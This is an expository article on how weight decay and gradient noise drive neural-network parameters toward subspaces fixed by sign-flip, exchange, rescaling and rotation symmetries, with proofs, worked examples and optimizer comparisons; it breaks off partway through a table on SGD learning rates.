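# How gradient noise and weight decay drive neural networks toward symmetric parameters

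## Symmetries of a network's loss and the parameter subspaces they fix

Different weights can make a neural network compute the same function. For example, swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with all the weights attached to them, changes the list of weights but not the network's output. A parameter symmetry is a transformation of the weights, like this one, that leaves the loss unchanged on every data point. Some weight settings are themselves unchanged by a given symmetry. Swapping two units, for instance, has no effect on the weights if the units are already identical. These unchanged settings form a subspace of weight space, and a network inside it behaves like a smaller network because a unit is zero, two units are copies of each other, or a matrix has lost rank.

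Since 2023, several groups have argued that two standard parts of training, a penalty on large weights and the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, draw networks toward these subspaces. If they are right, one mechanism produces sparse weights, low-rank matrices, dead units and collapsed representations, which researchers had mostly studied separately. The argument relies on the fact, which has a short proof, that gradient descent cannot leave such a subspace once it is exactly inside.

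### The training set-up

The vector θ contains all of the network's weights and biases. The loss ℓ(θ; x) measures how wrong the network is on a single data point x (an input and its label). The training loss L(θ) is the average of ℓ over the training set, and gradient descent moves θ in small steps against the gradient ∇L.

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is cheaper. At each step it draws a random minibatch of B data points and uses the average gradient g over those points alone:

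θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η g(t),

where η is the learning rate. Gradient noise is the difference g − ∇L. It averages to zero, and with independent draws its variance falls as 1/B. It also depends on where θ is. Noise can be strong at one setting of the weights and exactly zero, in some directions, at another, and most of what follows depends on this.

Weight decay adds a penalty γ‖θ‖² to the loss. The gradient of the penalty is 2γθ, so each SGD step also multiplies every weight by 1 − 2ηγ.

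### The common symmetries

*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the known symmetries component by component. A large network inherits the symmetries of its parts, so two-layer examples are enough.

If a unit adds u·tanh(w·x) to the next layer, where w holds its input weights and u its output weights, flipping the signs of both w and u leaves its contribution unchanged, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). Two weights u and w that enter the loss only through their product uw can be rescaled, since multiplying u by any nonzero number and dividing w by the same number leaves the product unchanged. Exchanging two units leaves the loss unchanged in any layer whose units share an activation function. Filters in a convolutional network and whole attention heads in a transformer can be exchanged in the same way.

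The last case concerns two matrices that the network multiplies together. In attention, the part of a transformer that determines how much one token draws on another, the score for a pair of tokens depends on the query matrix U and the key matrix V only through UVᵀ. Multiplying both on the right by the same orthogonal matrix Q leaves this product unchanged, because (UQ)(VQ)ᵀ = UVᵀ. Multiplying U by any invertible matrix and V by its inverse transpose also leaves the product unchanged, but orthogonal matrices preserve ‖θ‖² as well, so they remain symmetries with weight decay.

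Each of these symmetries includes at least one reflection, a transformation that flips the sign of some directions in weight space and leaves the rest unchanged. The table lists one reflection for each symmetry and the subspace it fixes.

| Symmetry | Example | Reflection | Symmetric subspace | Dimensions lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign flip | tanh unit | (w, u) → (−w, −u) | zero unit: w = 0, u = 0 | all weights of the unit |
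| Rescaling | two weights used only as a product | (u, w) → (−u, −w) | zero pair: u = w = 0 | 2 |
| Exchange | two units in one layer | θₐ ↔ θ_b | identical units: θₐ = θ_b | the weights of one unit |
| Joint rotation | query and key matrices | U → U(I − 2nnᵀ), V → V(I − 2nnᵀ) | lost rank: Un = 0, Vn = 0 | rows of U plus rows of V |

Here n is any unit vector. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which fine-tunes a model by adding the product of two thin matrices to a frozen weight matrix, has the same joint rotation symmetry as attention.

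### Why SGD cannot leave

A reflection has the form R = I − 2P, where P is an orthogonal projection. The loss is symmetric under R if ℓ(Rθ; x) = ℓ(θ; x) for every θ and x. The symmetric subspace is the set of θ with Pθ = 0, and the transverse directions, which lead out of it, are those in the image of P. When R exchanges two units, Pθ contains half the difference between their parameters, with opposite signs in the two slots, so Pθ = 0 means that the units have the same parameters. Ziyin (2024), in *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning*, named this property mirror symmetry and used it to unify all the cases in the table.

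The proof that SGD stays inside goes as follows. Let θ lie in the symmetric subspace and let n be a transverse direction. The reflection sends θ + sn to θ − sn, so

ℓ(θ + sn; x) = ℓ(θ − sn; x) for every number s.

The loss along n is therefore an even function of s. A differentiable even function has zero slope at s = 0, so the gradient has no component along n. This holds for every transverse n and every data point, so the gradient averaged over any minibatch has no transverse component. The decay term 2γθ has none either, since Pθ = 0. One step of SGD then gives Pθ(t+1) = Pθ(t) − ηPg(t) = 0.

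This argument is exact and holds for any learning rate, batch size or data. *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) defines an invariant set as a set of weights that SGD cannot leave once it starts inside, whatever the minibatches. The paper focuses on two kinds. In a sign invariant set, a unit's input weights, bias and output weights are all zero. In a permutation invariant set, two units in the same layer have identical input weights, biases and output weights. A fully connected network with m layers of width k has (m−1)k sign invariant sets and (m−1)k(k−1)/2 permutation invariant sets. With three layers of width 100, there are 200 sign invariant sets and 9,900 permutation invariant sets.

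Gradient noise also has no transverse component on the symmetric subspace, because it is the difference between the minibatch gradient and the full gradient, which both lie along the subspace. Noise added by hand with equal variance in all directions does have a transverse component, so it pushes the weights off the subspace. Dropout, which switches off units at random during training, also separates identical units, since one copy may be on while the other is off. It cannot move a zero unit away from zero, because the unit's gradient is zero whether it is on or off.

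The proof does not establish whether training ever reaches the subspace. *Topological Invariance and Breakdown in Learning* (Yang, Poggio and colleagues, 2025) showed that one training step multiplies the distance between two exchangeable units by a factor between 1 − ηK and 1 + ηK, where η is the learning rate and K bounds how fast the update changes with the weights (for plain gradient descent, roughly the largest curvature of the loss). If η is below 1/K, two units that start out different are still different after any finite number of steps, so they can collapse only in the sense that the distance between them shrinks toward zero.

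A network can also contain a redundant unit without being in a trap. Much of this geometry comes from *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons* (Fukumizu and Amari, 1999; published in *Neural Networks* in 2000). For networks with one hidden layer of tanh units, the paper describes all the weight settings at which a network with H units computes something that H − 1 units could compute. This happens when a unit's output weight is zero, when its input weights are all zero, or when two units have the same input weights up to sign. SGD leaves most of these settings. If two units have equal input weights but different output weights, their input weights receive different gradients and separate at the next step. Only the smaller set where the output weights are also equal is invariant.

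Fukumizu and Amari proved that each critical point of the smaller network, where the gradient of the full training loss is zero, becomes a line of critical points in the larger one. This happens because one unit's output weight v can be split between two copies of the unit as λv and (1−λ)v for any λ. Under a condition on the second derivatives, one part of the line consists of local minima and the rest of saddle points. They proposed this as an explanation for the long plateaus in training curves. The line meets the symmetric subspace, where the two units are identical, at λ = 1/2.

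### Curvature splits into two blocks

The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and it records curvature. On the symmetric subspace it takes a special form. Let n again be transverse and let m be a direction within the subspace. The reflection gives

ℓ(θ + sn + rm; x) = ℓ(θ − sn + rm; x).

Differentiating once in s and once in r, then setting both to zero, gives mᵀHn = −mᵀHn, so mᵀHn = 0. The Hessian therefore splits into one block for directions along the subspace and another for directions out of it, with no entries that mix the two. This split is the same for every data point. Yang and Ziyin (2025), in *An Equivariance Toolbox for Learning Dynamics*, extended the result beyond reflections by showing that a linear symmetry leaves the Hessian unchanged at any point the symmetry fixes.

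Ziyin works this out for a tanh network with one input and one output and the loss ½(Σᵢ uᵢ tanh(wᵢx) − y)². When all weights are zero, each unit contributes a 2×2 block to the Hessian, with zeros on the diagonal and −xy off it. The block's eigenvectors are (1, 1), with curvature −xy, and (1, −1), with curvature +xy. One of these curvatures is negative for any data point with xy ≠ 0, so the zero network is a saddle point. SGD stays at zero if it starts exactly there, but full-batch gradient descent without weight decay moves away from zero if it starts nearby and xy does not average to zero.

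Whether the surroundings of a symmetric subspace drain into it is therefore a separate matter from invariance. Write z = Pθ for the displacement out of the subspace. Near z = 0 the odd-order terms of the loss in z vanish, and to leading order SGD follows

z(t+1) = (I − ηH_B) z(t),

where H_B is the transverse block of the Hessian averaged over the current minibatch. The displacement gets multiplied by a random matrix at every step. Weight decay adds 2γ to every eigenvalue of that matrix H_B and so pulls inward; the variation of H_B from one minibatch to the next can pull inward too, which is less obvious.

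### Continuous symmetries count through their reflections

Sign flips and exchanges are discrete, whereas rescalings and rotations form continuous families. Ziyin points out that the constraints that trap parameters come only from the reflections a family contains, not from its continuity. The rotations, taken broadly to include mirror images, contain I − 2nnᵀ for every unit vector n, which is why a rank can vanish in any direction. Some continuous symmetries contain no reflection, such as shifting all the inputs of a softmax by a constant or scaling the weights in front of a batch normalization layer. *Parameter Symmetry Breaking and Restoration Determines the Hierarchical Learning in AI Systems* (Ziyin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists both as having no symmetric state.

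The shift also produces a different kind of invariant set. As Chen and colleagues note, SGD without weight decay never changes the sum of the shifted weights, so every run stays on the plane where it began. But every point in weight space lies on such a plane, and being on one does not make the network simpler.

A continuous symmetry also generates a family of equivalent weights, which is different from the subspace the symmetry fixes. For the loss (uw − 1)², the family through a point with nonzero weights is a hyperbola on which uw is constant. The loss is constant along each hyperbola, so training moves between hyperbolas as it reduces the loss. At a minimum, the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue along the curve. The fixed subspaces are the origin and the two lines u = w and u = −w. The lines are fixed because rescaling by w/u swaps the two weights, and rescaling by −w/u swaps them and flips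 both signs. The loss varies along these lines, and the curvature across them need not be zero.

The same example shows that a trap is not always harmful. The line u = w contains the perfect solution u = w = 1, so a run confined to it can still reach zero loss. On the line u = −w, the product uw is never positive, so the lowest loss gradient descent can reach is 1, at the origin.

It also matters whether the invariant set is straight. *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that discrete steps preserve a straight invariant set but not necessarily a curved one. For a ReLU unit, which outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through unchanged, Ziyin and colleagues give the balanced condition ‖u‖ = ‖w‖ as the symmetric state of the rescaling. This set is curved when u and w are vectors. Gradient flow, which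 is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, preserves it. A finite step generally leaves it, because the step changes ‖u‖² − ‖w‖² by η² times the difference between the squared gradient norms for u and w.

### Units without an exact sign flip

ReLU units allow rescaling by positive numbers only. Flipping the signs of the input weights w and output weights u turns u·ReLU(w·x) into −u·ReLU(−w·x), which is a different function, so ReLU units lack the sign-flip symmetry that keeps a zero tanh unit at zero. A zero ReLU unit still stays at zero, because the gradient with respect to u is proportional to the unit's activation, which is ReLU(0) = 0, and the gradient with respect to w is proportional to u, which is also zero.

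The reflection argument extends to this case with a small change. The two functions above differ by u·|w·x|, which is second order when the unit is near zero and so does not affect the first derivative at zero. Chen and colleagues prove that the symmetric subspace is invariant if |ℓ(Rθ; x) − ℓ(θ; x)| shrinks faster than the distance from θ to the subspace. This condition covers zero units for common activation functions σ with σ(0) = 0, such as ReLU, GELU and SiLU. The curvature result carries over less directly. For ReLU, the second-order term near a zero unit depends on the sign of w·x, so there is no single transverse block.

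With the logistic function, by contrast, a zero unit does not stay at zero. Since σ(0) = 1/2, its output weights receive a gradient at the first step. A logistic unit does have a kind of sign-flip symmetry if the next layer's bias compensates: the map (w, u, b) → (−w, −u, b + u) leaves the function unchanged and fixes every zero unit. But this map is not a reflection of the form I − 2P, so the symmetry does not prevent the unit from leaving zero.

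A unit can also die for reasons unrelated to symmetry. Joudaki and colleagues distinguish cloned units from frozen ones, whose activation function is flat on every input they receive, as when a ReLU unit has a large negative bias. A frozen unit's input weights receive no gradient, so they stay at their current values, which can be far from zero. Because freezing depends on the data, inputs from a new range may unfreeze the unit.

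### Which optimizers keep the trap

The invariance proof was for SGD, but large models mostly train with Adam. For each weight separately, Adam divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. A symmetric subspace still traps the parameters under a different optimizer if applying R to the gradients applies R to the resulting update. Every gradient on the subspace satisfies Rg = g, so the update is then unchanged by R and lies in the subspace.

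SGD passes this test for every reflection, with or without momentum. *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) proves that SGD respects all rotations of weight space while Adam does not. Adam still passes the test for reflections that only reorder weights and flip signs, because reordering commutes with squaring and squaring removes signs. Zero units and identical units are therefore as inescapable under Adam as under SGD, provided that the running averages also match, a condition Joudaki and colleagues state for identical units. Two units with the same weights but different averages will separate again.

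Adam, however, does not always preserve lost rank. Suppose U and V have lost the direction n = (2, −1)/√5, and some row of the gradient of U is (1, 2), which is orthogonal to n as the proof requires. Adam's first step depends almost entirely on the signs of the gradient, so the corresponding row of the update is proportional to (1, 1). This is not orthogonal to n, so the update restores the lost rank. Adam does preserve a lost rank if n points along a coordinate axis or halfway between two axes, because the columns of U and V are then zero or identical up to sign.

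Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, sorted nine optimizers by whether they respect joint rotations of two multiplied matrices. Gradient descent, Muon, Shampoo and a version of Adam with one shared step size do; Adam, RMSProp, signSGD with momentum, Lion and Adafactor do not. Singh also trained pairs of transformers that initially differed only by a rotation inside each attention head. Under Adam, the two copies diverged at the first step, and by the end of training their query-key products differed by 56%. These runs test whether Adam respects the rotation, not whether a network started at reduced rank regains its rank. Still, the algebra leaves little doubt that an exact trap cannot explain why low rank persists in a network trained with Adam, except in the special directions.

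An optimizer can keep weights in a subspace fixed by a symmetry without pulling other weights toward it. *Percolation Dynamics in Optimization* (Ramachandran and Sra, 2026) gives sufficient conditions for the pull to carry over to Adam and to AdamW, the variant that applies weight decay separately from the gradient, and reports measurements of those conditions on a trained transformer.

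## Proofs that weight decay favours symmetric parameters

An exact trap matters only if something brings the weights to it. Weight decay does this for a geometric reason. Any θ splits into a part inside the symmetric subspace, (I − P)θ, and a transverse displacement, Pθ. The two parts are perpendicular, so

‖θ‖² = ‖(I − P)θ‖² + ‖Pθ‖².

Removing the displacement therefore lowers the penalty by exactly γ‖Pθ‖². For two exchangeable units, removing it means replacing the weights of both with their average. Replacing weights of 3 and 1 with 2 and 2, for example, lowers the squared norm from 10 to 8.

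The deletion may also raise the training loss L (here always without the penalty). For a given θ, the projected weights have the lower total once γ exceeds

[L((I − P)θ) − L(θ)] / ‖Pθ‖².

This value is finite for every θ outside the subspace, but it varies with θ and could be unbounded. Ziyin proved that a single value is enough for all θ if the eigenvalues of the Hessian of L never fall below some constant λ_min, which may be negative. Every minimum of the penalized loss then lies in the symmetric subspace when γ is above some finite value.

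### Where the threshold lies

The proof works by making the whole loss convex. Weight decay raises every eigenvalue of the Hessian by 2γ, so once 2γ exceeds −λ_min, the loss is strictly convex and has only one minimum. The mirror image of a minimum is also a minimum, so a sole minimum must be its own mirror image, which puts it in the symmetric subspace. (Ziyin's text gives the shift as γ, which would be right for a penalty of (γ/2)‖θ‖². With γ‖θ‖², which the paper also uses, it is 2γ.)

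Convexity in the transverse directions is enough for this result. At any point in the subspace, L has zero slope in every transverse direction. Let −c be the most negative curvature that L has in any transverse direction, at any point. At a distance s from the subspace along a transverse direction, the slope of L is at least −cs and the penalty adds 2γs, so the total slope is at least (2γ − c)s. If γ > c/2, the penalized loss increases with distance from the subspace and has no stationary points outside it. The loss can still have negative curvature along the subspace, so there may be several symmetric minima.

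Ziyin calls the assumption about the Hessian benign because any twice continuously differentiable function satisfies it on a bounded region. But over all of weight space it fails even for ½(uw − a)², whose curvature along (1, −1) at u = w = t is a − t², which has no lower bound. This failure doesn't affect the result for global minima. If L is never negative, a global minimum has ‖θ‖² ≤ L(0)/γ, since otherwise setting all weights to zero would give a lower regularised loss, and the assumption holds inside that ball. For other local minima, the result does need the assumption. For example, 1 + cos(s³) is even in s, but with weight decay it still has local minima away from zero at every γ, because its slope oscillates between −3s² and 3s² while the slope of the penalty grows only as 2γs.

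### Why a squared penalty can produce exact zeros

Textbooks teach that an L2 penalty, on squared weights, makes weights smaller but not zero, while an L1 penalty, on absolute values, sets some of them exactly to zero. In linear regression with one weight, the L2-penalized loss ½(w − a)² + γw² has its minimum at w = a/(1 + 2γ), which is nonzero for every finite γ unless a = 0. As w approaches 0, the gradient of the penalty, 2γw, vanishes, but the gradient of the data term, w − a, approaches −a.

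A reflection symmetry changes this because the pull of the data also fades. Near the symmetric subspace, the pulls of the data and of weight decay are both proportional to the distance s from the subspace, so the one with the larger coefficient is stronger however small s becomes.

Ziyin expresses this as an equivalence. Let s = ‖Pθ‖ and substitute |z| = s². The part of the penalty that acts on the displacement becomes γ|z|, an L1 penalty on z. Near the subspace, the training loss contains only even powers of s, so its slope with respect to |z| is finite at z = 0 and the penalty can outweigh it. Without the symmetry, the loss would generally contain a term proportional to s = √|z|, whose slope is infinite at z = 0, so no finite L1 penalty could keep z at zero.

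### A product of two weights

The simplest case with an exact solution is

½(uw − a)² + γ(u² + w²), with a > 0.

For a fixed product p = uw, the penalty is smallest when |u| = |w|, where u² + w² = 2|p|. The problem then reduces to minimizing ½(p − a)² + 2γ|p| over p, which is a regression with an L1 penalty. The solution is

p = max(a − 2γ, 0).

Statisticians call this soft thresholding. With a = 1 and γ = 0.2, the best product is 0.6, reached at u = w = ±√0.6 ≈ ±0.77. When γ is 0.5 or more, the best product is exactly 0.

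The Hessian at the origin gives the same threshold. Its diagonal entries are 2γ and its off-diagonal entries are −a, so the curvature is 2γ − a along (1, 1) and 2γ + a along (1, −1). The origin is a saddle point when γ < a/2 and a minimum when γ > a/2. At γ = a/2, the curvature along (1, 1) is zero, and the origin is a minimum only because of a fourth-order term.

The two reflections in this problem, which fix the lines u = w and u = −w, have different thresholds. Any positive γ puts the minimum on the line u = w, because equal weights have the smallest penalty among pairs with the same positive product. The minimum reaches the line u = −w only once γ has increased to a/2.

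A symmetric minimum can have nonzero weights. In another example from Ziyin, the loss is (w₁ + w₂ − 1)² + γ(w₁² + w₂²). Swapping w₁ and w₂ leaves this loss unchanged, but flipping their signs does not. For every positive γ, the minimum is at w₁ = w₂ = 1/(2 + γ).

Ziyin, Li and Meng (2022), in *Exact Solutions of a Deep Linear Network*, found the corresponding threshold for a network with one hidden layer of linear units and one output. Their loss is the expected squared error without the factor ½, with decay γ_u on the output weights and γ_w on the input weights. The zero network is the global minimum exactly when

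‖E[xy]‖² ≤ γ_u γ_w.

Here E[xy] is the average of input times label, which measures the strength of the linear signal in the data. The condition does not depend on the width of the hidden layer. With equal decay it becomes γ ≥ ‖E[xy]‖, which is twice the threshold above because the loss lacks the ½. The condition depends on the product of the two decay strengths because the network can shift its norm into whichever layer has the weaker decay. As the decay on one layer goes to zero, the decay required on the other layer for collapse grows without limit.

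### Matrices lose rank one singular value at a time

The same argument applies to two matrices A and B that enter the loss only through W = ABᵀ. The nuclear norm ‖W‖_*, the sum of the singular values of W, replaces |p|, and ‖A‖² + ‖B‖² ≥ 2‖W‖_*, with equality when AᵀA = BᵀB. The weight decay penalty on A and B is therefore at least 2γ‖W‖_*. This bound is an L1 penalty on the singular values, and setting a singular value to zero lowers the rank of W.

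Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, proved that the correspondence also holds for local minima, for any differentiable loss. The pair (A, B) is a local minimum of the decayed loss if and only if AᵀA = BᵀB and ABᵀ is a local minimum of L(W) + 2γ‖W‖_* among matrices whose rank the factorization allows. (Their penalty is λ/2 times the squared norms, so their λ is 2γ.) To derive the balance condition, let G be the gradient of L with respect to W. At a stationary point, GB = −2γA and GᵀA = −2γB. Multiplying the first equation on the left by Aᵀ and the second by Bᵀ gives AᵀGB = −2γAᵀA and BᵀGᵀA = −2γBᵀB. The left-hand sides are transposes and the right-hand sides are symmetric, so AᵀA = BᵀB.

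This matters even before training converges. Under gradient flow, the difference AᵀA − BᵀB decays as e^(−4γt), regardless of the data. Kobayashi and colleagues use this to prove that the gap between the two penalized losses shrinks exponentially, as long as A and B stay bounded. For plain gradient descent with learning rate 0.1 and γ = 0.00025, the time constant for AᵀA − BᵀB is about 10,000 steps.

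For the loss ½‖ABᵀ − D‖², with enough columns in A and B, weight decay of strength γ lowers each singular value of D by 2γ, or to zero if it is smaller than that. If D has singular values 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, then γ = 0.2 turns them into 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and the rank falls from five to three. Kobayashi and colleagues ran gradient descent on a 5×5 problem with this D and saw the singular values fall linearly with the decay strength until each one vanished. If a single matrix W replaced the product, weight decay would only shrink it to D/(1 + 2γ), which has full rank at any γ.

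### Three or more factors

More factors make the penalty steeper near zero. Kolb, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Weight Factorization*, proved that weight decay on k factors multiplied elementwise has the same local and global minima as a penalty of kγ|p|^(2/k) on each product p. Two factors give the L1 penalty, a case they trace to Hoff's 2017 work on linear models. With three or more factors, the penalty is non-convex and has infinite slope at p = 0.

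Ziyin, Li and Meng proved that in linear networks with two or more hidden layers, the origin is a local minimum at any positive γ, however strong the signal. For example, every second derivative of ½(uvw − a)² contains at least one of the weights and so vanishes at the origin, leaving only the 2γ from weight decay. Earlier work had shown that without decay every local minimum of such a network is global, so weight decay alone creates the bad minimum at the origin.

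The table compares the global minima for a = 1, with the same ½ in front of the squared error in each column.

| γ | One weight | Product of two weights | Product of three weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.8 | 0.78 |
| 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.63 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

As the weight decay γ increases, the product of two weights at the global minimum shrinks smoothly to zero, while the product of three jumps from 0.5 to 0 at γ ≈ 0.198. With three weights, a nonzero local minimum remains until γ ≈ 0.236, so for any positive γ below that value the result of training depends on where it starts. One cannot detect this dependence from the transverse curvature at a single point.

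Ziyin, Li and Meng argue that common initialization schemes can start a deep network inside the basin around zero when the signal is weak. In their experiments on synthetic data, networks with two hidden layers of 32 ReLU or tanh units stayed stuck at the zero solution when ‖E[xy]‖ was small, though a linear regression on the same data did not. They also increased the weight decay on ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. Its performance eventually fell to that of a model that has learned nothing, while a linear model's never did. This matches the theory qualitatively, but ResNet18 has nonlinear units and skip connections, so the linear calculation cannot predict the weight decay at which its performance should drop.

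### How many distinct units a layer can keep

If weight decay merges units that are close together, it may limit how many different units a layer can have. In their 2025 paper on symmetry breaking and restoration, Ziyin and colleagues proposed a "space quantization" conjecture, which says that any two units in a layer that still differ after training are separated by at least a constant times some positive power of the regularization strength. Weight decay also confines the units to a ball, which can hold only finitely many points with a minimum distance between them. If the conjecture is true, the number of distinct units therefore has an upper limit that does not depend on the layer's width.

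They proved a special case. Take a global minimum with two different units θ₁ and θ₂, and replace both with their average. The penalty falls by ½γ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖². By symmetry the first-order change in the training loss is zero, so the loss rises by at most K‖θ₁ − θ₂‖², where K bounds how fast the gradient changes. A global minimum cannot be improved, so K ≥ γ/2. To turn this into a count, the proof assumes that K falls with the number m of active units as K₀m^(−α). It follows that

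m ≤ (2K₀/γ)^(1/α).

This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption about K. The assumption is plausible if the network's output is an average over m units, since each unit then contributes a share of order 1/m, but networks generally sum their units without that factor. The result also covers only global minima, and it gives no minimum gap because the distance between the units cancels out of the inequality. The theorem includes a version with a gap, for losses whose gradient changes by at most K times a power of the distance greater than one. However, a function that satisfies this everywhere has a constant gradient, so that version applies to no real network. The conjecture therefore remains open.

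Ziyin and colleagues' evidence for a ceiling comes from networks with two hidden layers, trained to copy 300-dimensional random inputs. With a weight decay of 0.001, the rank of the hidden representation stopped growing as the layers got wider. This result is weaker than the conjecture, because a low-rank representation can still contain many different units.

### Does practical weight decay reach the threshold?

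Ziyin's theorem shows that a threshold exists, but it doesn't show that networks are trained above it. When γ is large enough to make the whole loss convex, the only minimum is unchanged by every reflection. All exchangeable units in a layer are then identical, and in a tanh network they are all zero. Such a network has learned almost nothing, so a useful network must be trained with a smaller γ. In practice, it therefore matters which individual symmetries have lower thresholds.

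For squared error, these lower thresholds depend on how much the network still gets wrong. Let f be the network's output and use the loss ½(f − y)². If the reflection leaves f unchanged, the first derivative of f in a transverse direction n vanishes on the symmetric subspace, and the curvature of L along n is

E[(f − y) nᵀ(∇²f)n].

This is an average of the remaining errors, weighted by how the output bends along n. If the network fits every data point, the curvature is zero, and with any positive γ a small step off the subspace raises the loss. For a tanh unit at zero that takes the inputs directly and feeds a single output through its own weight, the condition for staying there is 2γ > ‖E[(f − y)x]‖. Weak decay can therefore hold a unit at zero if the remaining error is almost uncorrelated with the unit's inputs. Ziyin's ResNet18 experiments use decay coefficients of 0.0005 and 0.001, which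 by this condition are large enough to keep redundant units at zero, but not units that could still reduce the error substantially.

The theorem also assumes an L2 penalty, whose gradient passes through the optimizer along with the gradient of the loss. AdamW instead subtracts ηλθ directly from the weights at each step, where λ is the decay coefficient. Xie and Li (2024) proved in *Implicit Bias of AdamW* that, under mild conditions on the learning rate, if full-batch AdamW converges, it converges to a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for minimizing the original loss with no weight larger than 1/λ in absolute value. Weights within this bound are not penalized. At the common setting λ = 0.1, the bound is 10, so in the product example with a = 1, the solution u = w = 1 is well within it and the decay does not shrink the product toward zero.

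Kobayashi and colleagues reach a compatible result by keeping the small constant ε that Adam adds to its denominator. For weights much smaller than 1/λ, they find that the stationary points of AdamW match those of an L2 penalty with γ = ελ/2. Their language-model runs use ε = 10⁻⁸, so λ = 0.1 corresponds to γ = 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. A penalty this weak can still affect which of several equally good solutions training reaches, but it cannot remove a singular value that noticeably lowers the loss.

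Even so, they measured lower rank in attention layers under stronger AdamW decay. A likely reason is that neither theorem covers real training, which uses minibatches and stops before it converges. Gradient noise keeps Adam's denominator near the typical size of a minibatch gradient, far above ε, so the effective penalty is much stronger and differs for each weight.

Experiments confirm that the form of decay matters. *Never Saddle for Reparameterized Steepest Descent as Mirror Flow* (2026) compares AdamW with Adam plus an ordinary L2 penalty on image classifiers whose weights are products of several factors. With the L2 penalty, more factors gave sparser weights at both weak and strong decay, as the theory of products predicts. With AdamW, more factors gave sparser weights only at strong decay, and at weak decay the sum of absolute weights grew more when there were more factors.

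The effect of a given decay coefficient also depends on the optimizer. *Spectral Weight Decay* (2026) tests a decoupled decay designed to lower rank directly. To reach a mean effective rank of about 300, this decay needed a coefficient of 0.4 with Muon, 0.8 with Adam and 4 with Lion.

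## Proofs that gradient noise can pull training into a symmetric subspace

Weight decay is often too weak to hold a unit at zero while that unit could still reduce the error. Gradient noise can add to the pull of weight decay, and it can even draw the weights into a symmetric subspace when the average loss pushes them out. Noise normally spreads things apart, but the part of gradient noise perpendicular to the subspace is zero on the subspace and, close by, proportional to the distance from it. The noise therefore changes that distance by random percentages, which tends to shrink it, because a 10% increase followed by a 10% decrease leaves it smaller than it started.

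### Why noise that fades with distance attracts

Suppose a distance grows by 50% on one step and shrinks by 50% on the next. The percentage changes average to zero, but each pair of steps multiplies the distance by 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Small fractional changes of +ε and −ε multiply it by 1 − ε², which lowers its logarithm by about ε²/2 per step.

The continuous-time version is geometric Brownian motion,

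dθ = μθ dt + ζθ dW,

where μ is the average growth rate, ζ is the strength of the noise and W is Brownian motion, the running total of many tiny independent kicks. Take θ > 0 and let z = log θ. Itô's lemma, the chain rule for random processes, keeps a second-order term that the ordinary chain rule drops, because the squared kicks add up to dt. It gives

dz = (μ − ζ²/2) dt + ζ dW.

The noise in z has the same strength everywhere, so the drift outweighs it in the long run. If μ < ζ²/2, z falls without limit and θ goes to zero, even when μ is positive.

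A run may still move farther away before that happens. With p = 1 − 2μ/ζ², the expected value of θᵖ stays constant, so a run that starts at θ₀ has probability (θ₀/ε)ᵖ of ever reaching a larger distance ε. For μ = ζ²/4, p is ½, and a run that starts at ε/100 has a one in ten chance of reaching ε. Based on this behaviour, Chen and colleagues call an invariant set stochastically attractive if, for any distance ε and any probability ρ above zero, runs that start close enough have at most a chance ρ of ever getting as far away as ε.

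### A local maximum that attracts

To apply this to training, Chen and colleagues replace SGD with a stochastic differential equation whose steps have the same mean and variance. In one dimension, with the symmetric subspace at θ = 0, it is

dθ = −L′(θ) dt + √(2D(θ)) dW,

where D(θ) is η/(2B) times the variance of the single-example gradient. The slope L′ is zero at θ = 0, and so are D and its first derivative. Close to zero the equation therefore becomes geometric Brownian motion with μ = −L″(0) and ζ² = D″(0). Their theorem says that, if D″(0) > 0, the subspace is attractive when

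L″(0) + ½D″(0) > 0

and not attractive when the sum is negative. If the curvature of the loss on single examples has variance v at zero, then D″(0) = ηv/B. Noise can thus overcome an average curvature as negative as −ηv/(2B), a limit that grows with the learning rate and shrinks with the batch size.

The double well L(θ) = ¼(θ² − μ)² with noise ζθ dW makes this concrete. It has minima at ±√μ and a local maximum at 0, where the curvature is −μ. The long-run density of θ is proportional to

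|θ|^(2μ/ζ² − 2) · e^(−θ²/ζ²).

(The paper prints an extra factor of 2/ζ² in the exponent of θ, apparently by mistake, since its stated threshold follows from the density given here.) When μ = 1 and ζ < 1, the density has two peaks at ±√(1 − ζ²), which are closer to zero than the minima. For ζ between 1 and √2, the density is infinite at zero, but the area under the spike is finite, so runs keep approaching zero and leaving again. From ζ = √2, the area is infinite and all the probability ends up at zero. More generally, training settles on this local maximum whenever μ ≤ ζ²/2. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, the share of runs near zero jumped at this noise level.

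### The exact criterion for SGD

Actual SGD takes finite steps. With one transverse direction, each step multiplies the displacement by 1 − ηh, where h is the curvature of the current minibatch in that direction. The logarithm of the distance is then a sum of independent terms log|1 − ηh|, and by the law of large numbers it changes at an average rate per step of

Λ = E log|1 − ηh|.

Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2021), in *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima*, proved that SGD on a quadratic loss converges to the maximum if the Lyapunov exponent Λ is negative. Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Type-II Saddles and Probabilistic Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, proved the converse as well.

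Let h be 1 or −1.2 with equal chance. The average curvature is −0.1, so full-batch gradient descent moves away from the subspace at any learning rate. For SGD,

Λ = ½ log|(1 − η)(1 + 1.2η)|,

which is negative for η between 1/6 ≈ 0.167 and about 1.38. The table shows what happens at four learning rates.

| η | Distance multiplied by | Typical factor per step | Factor for the mean square | Typical run |
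|---|---|---|---|---|
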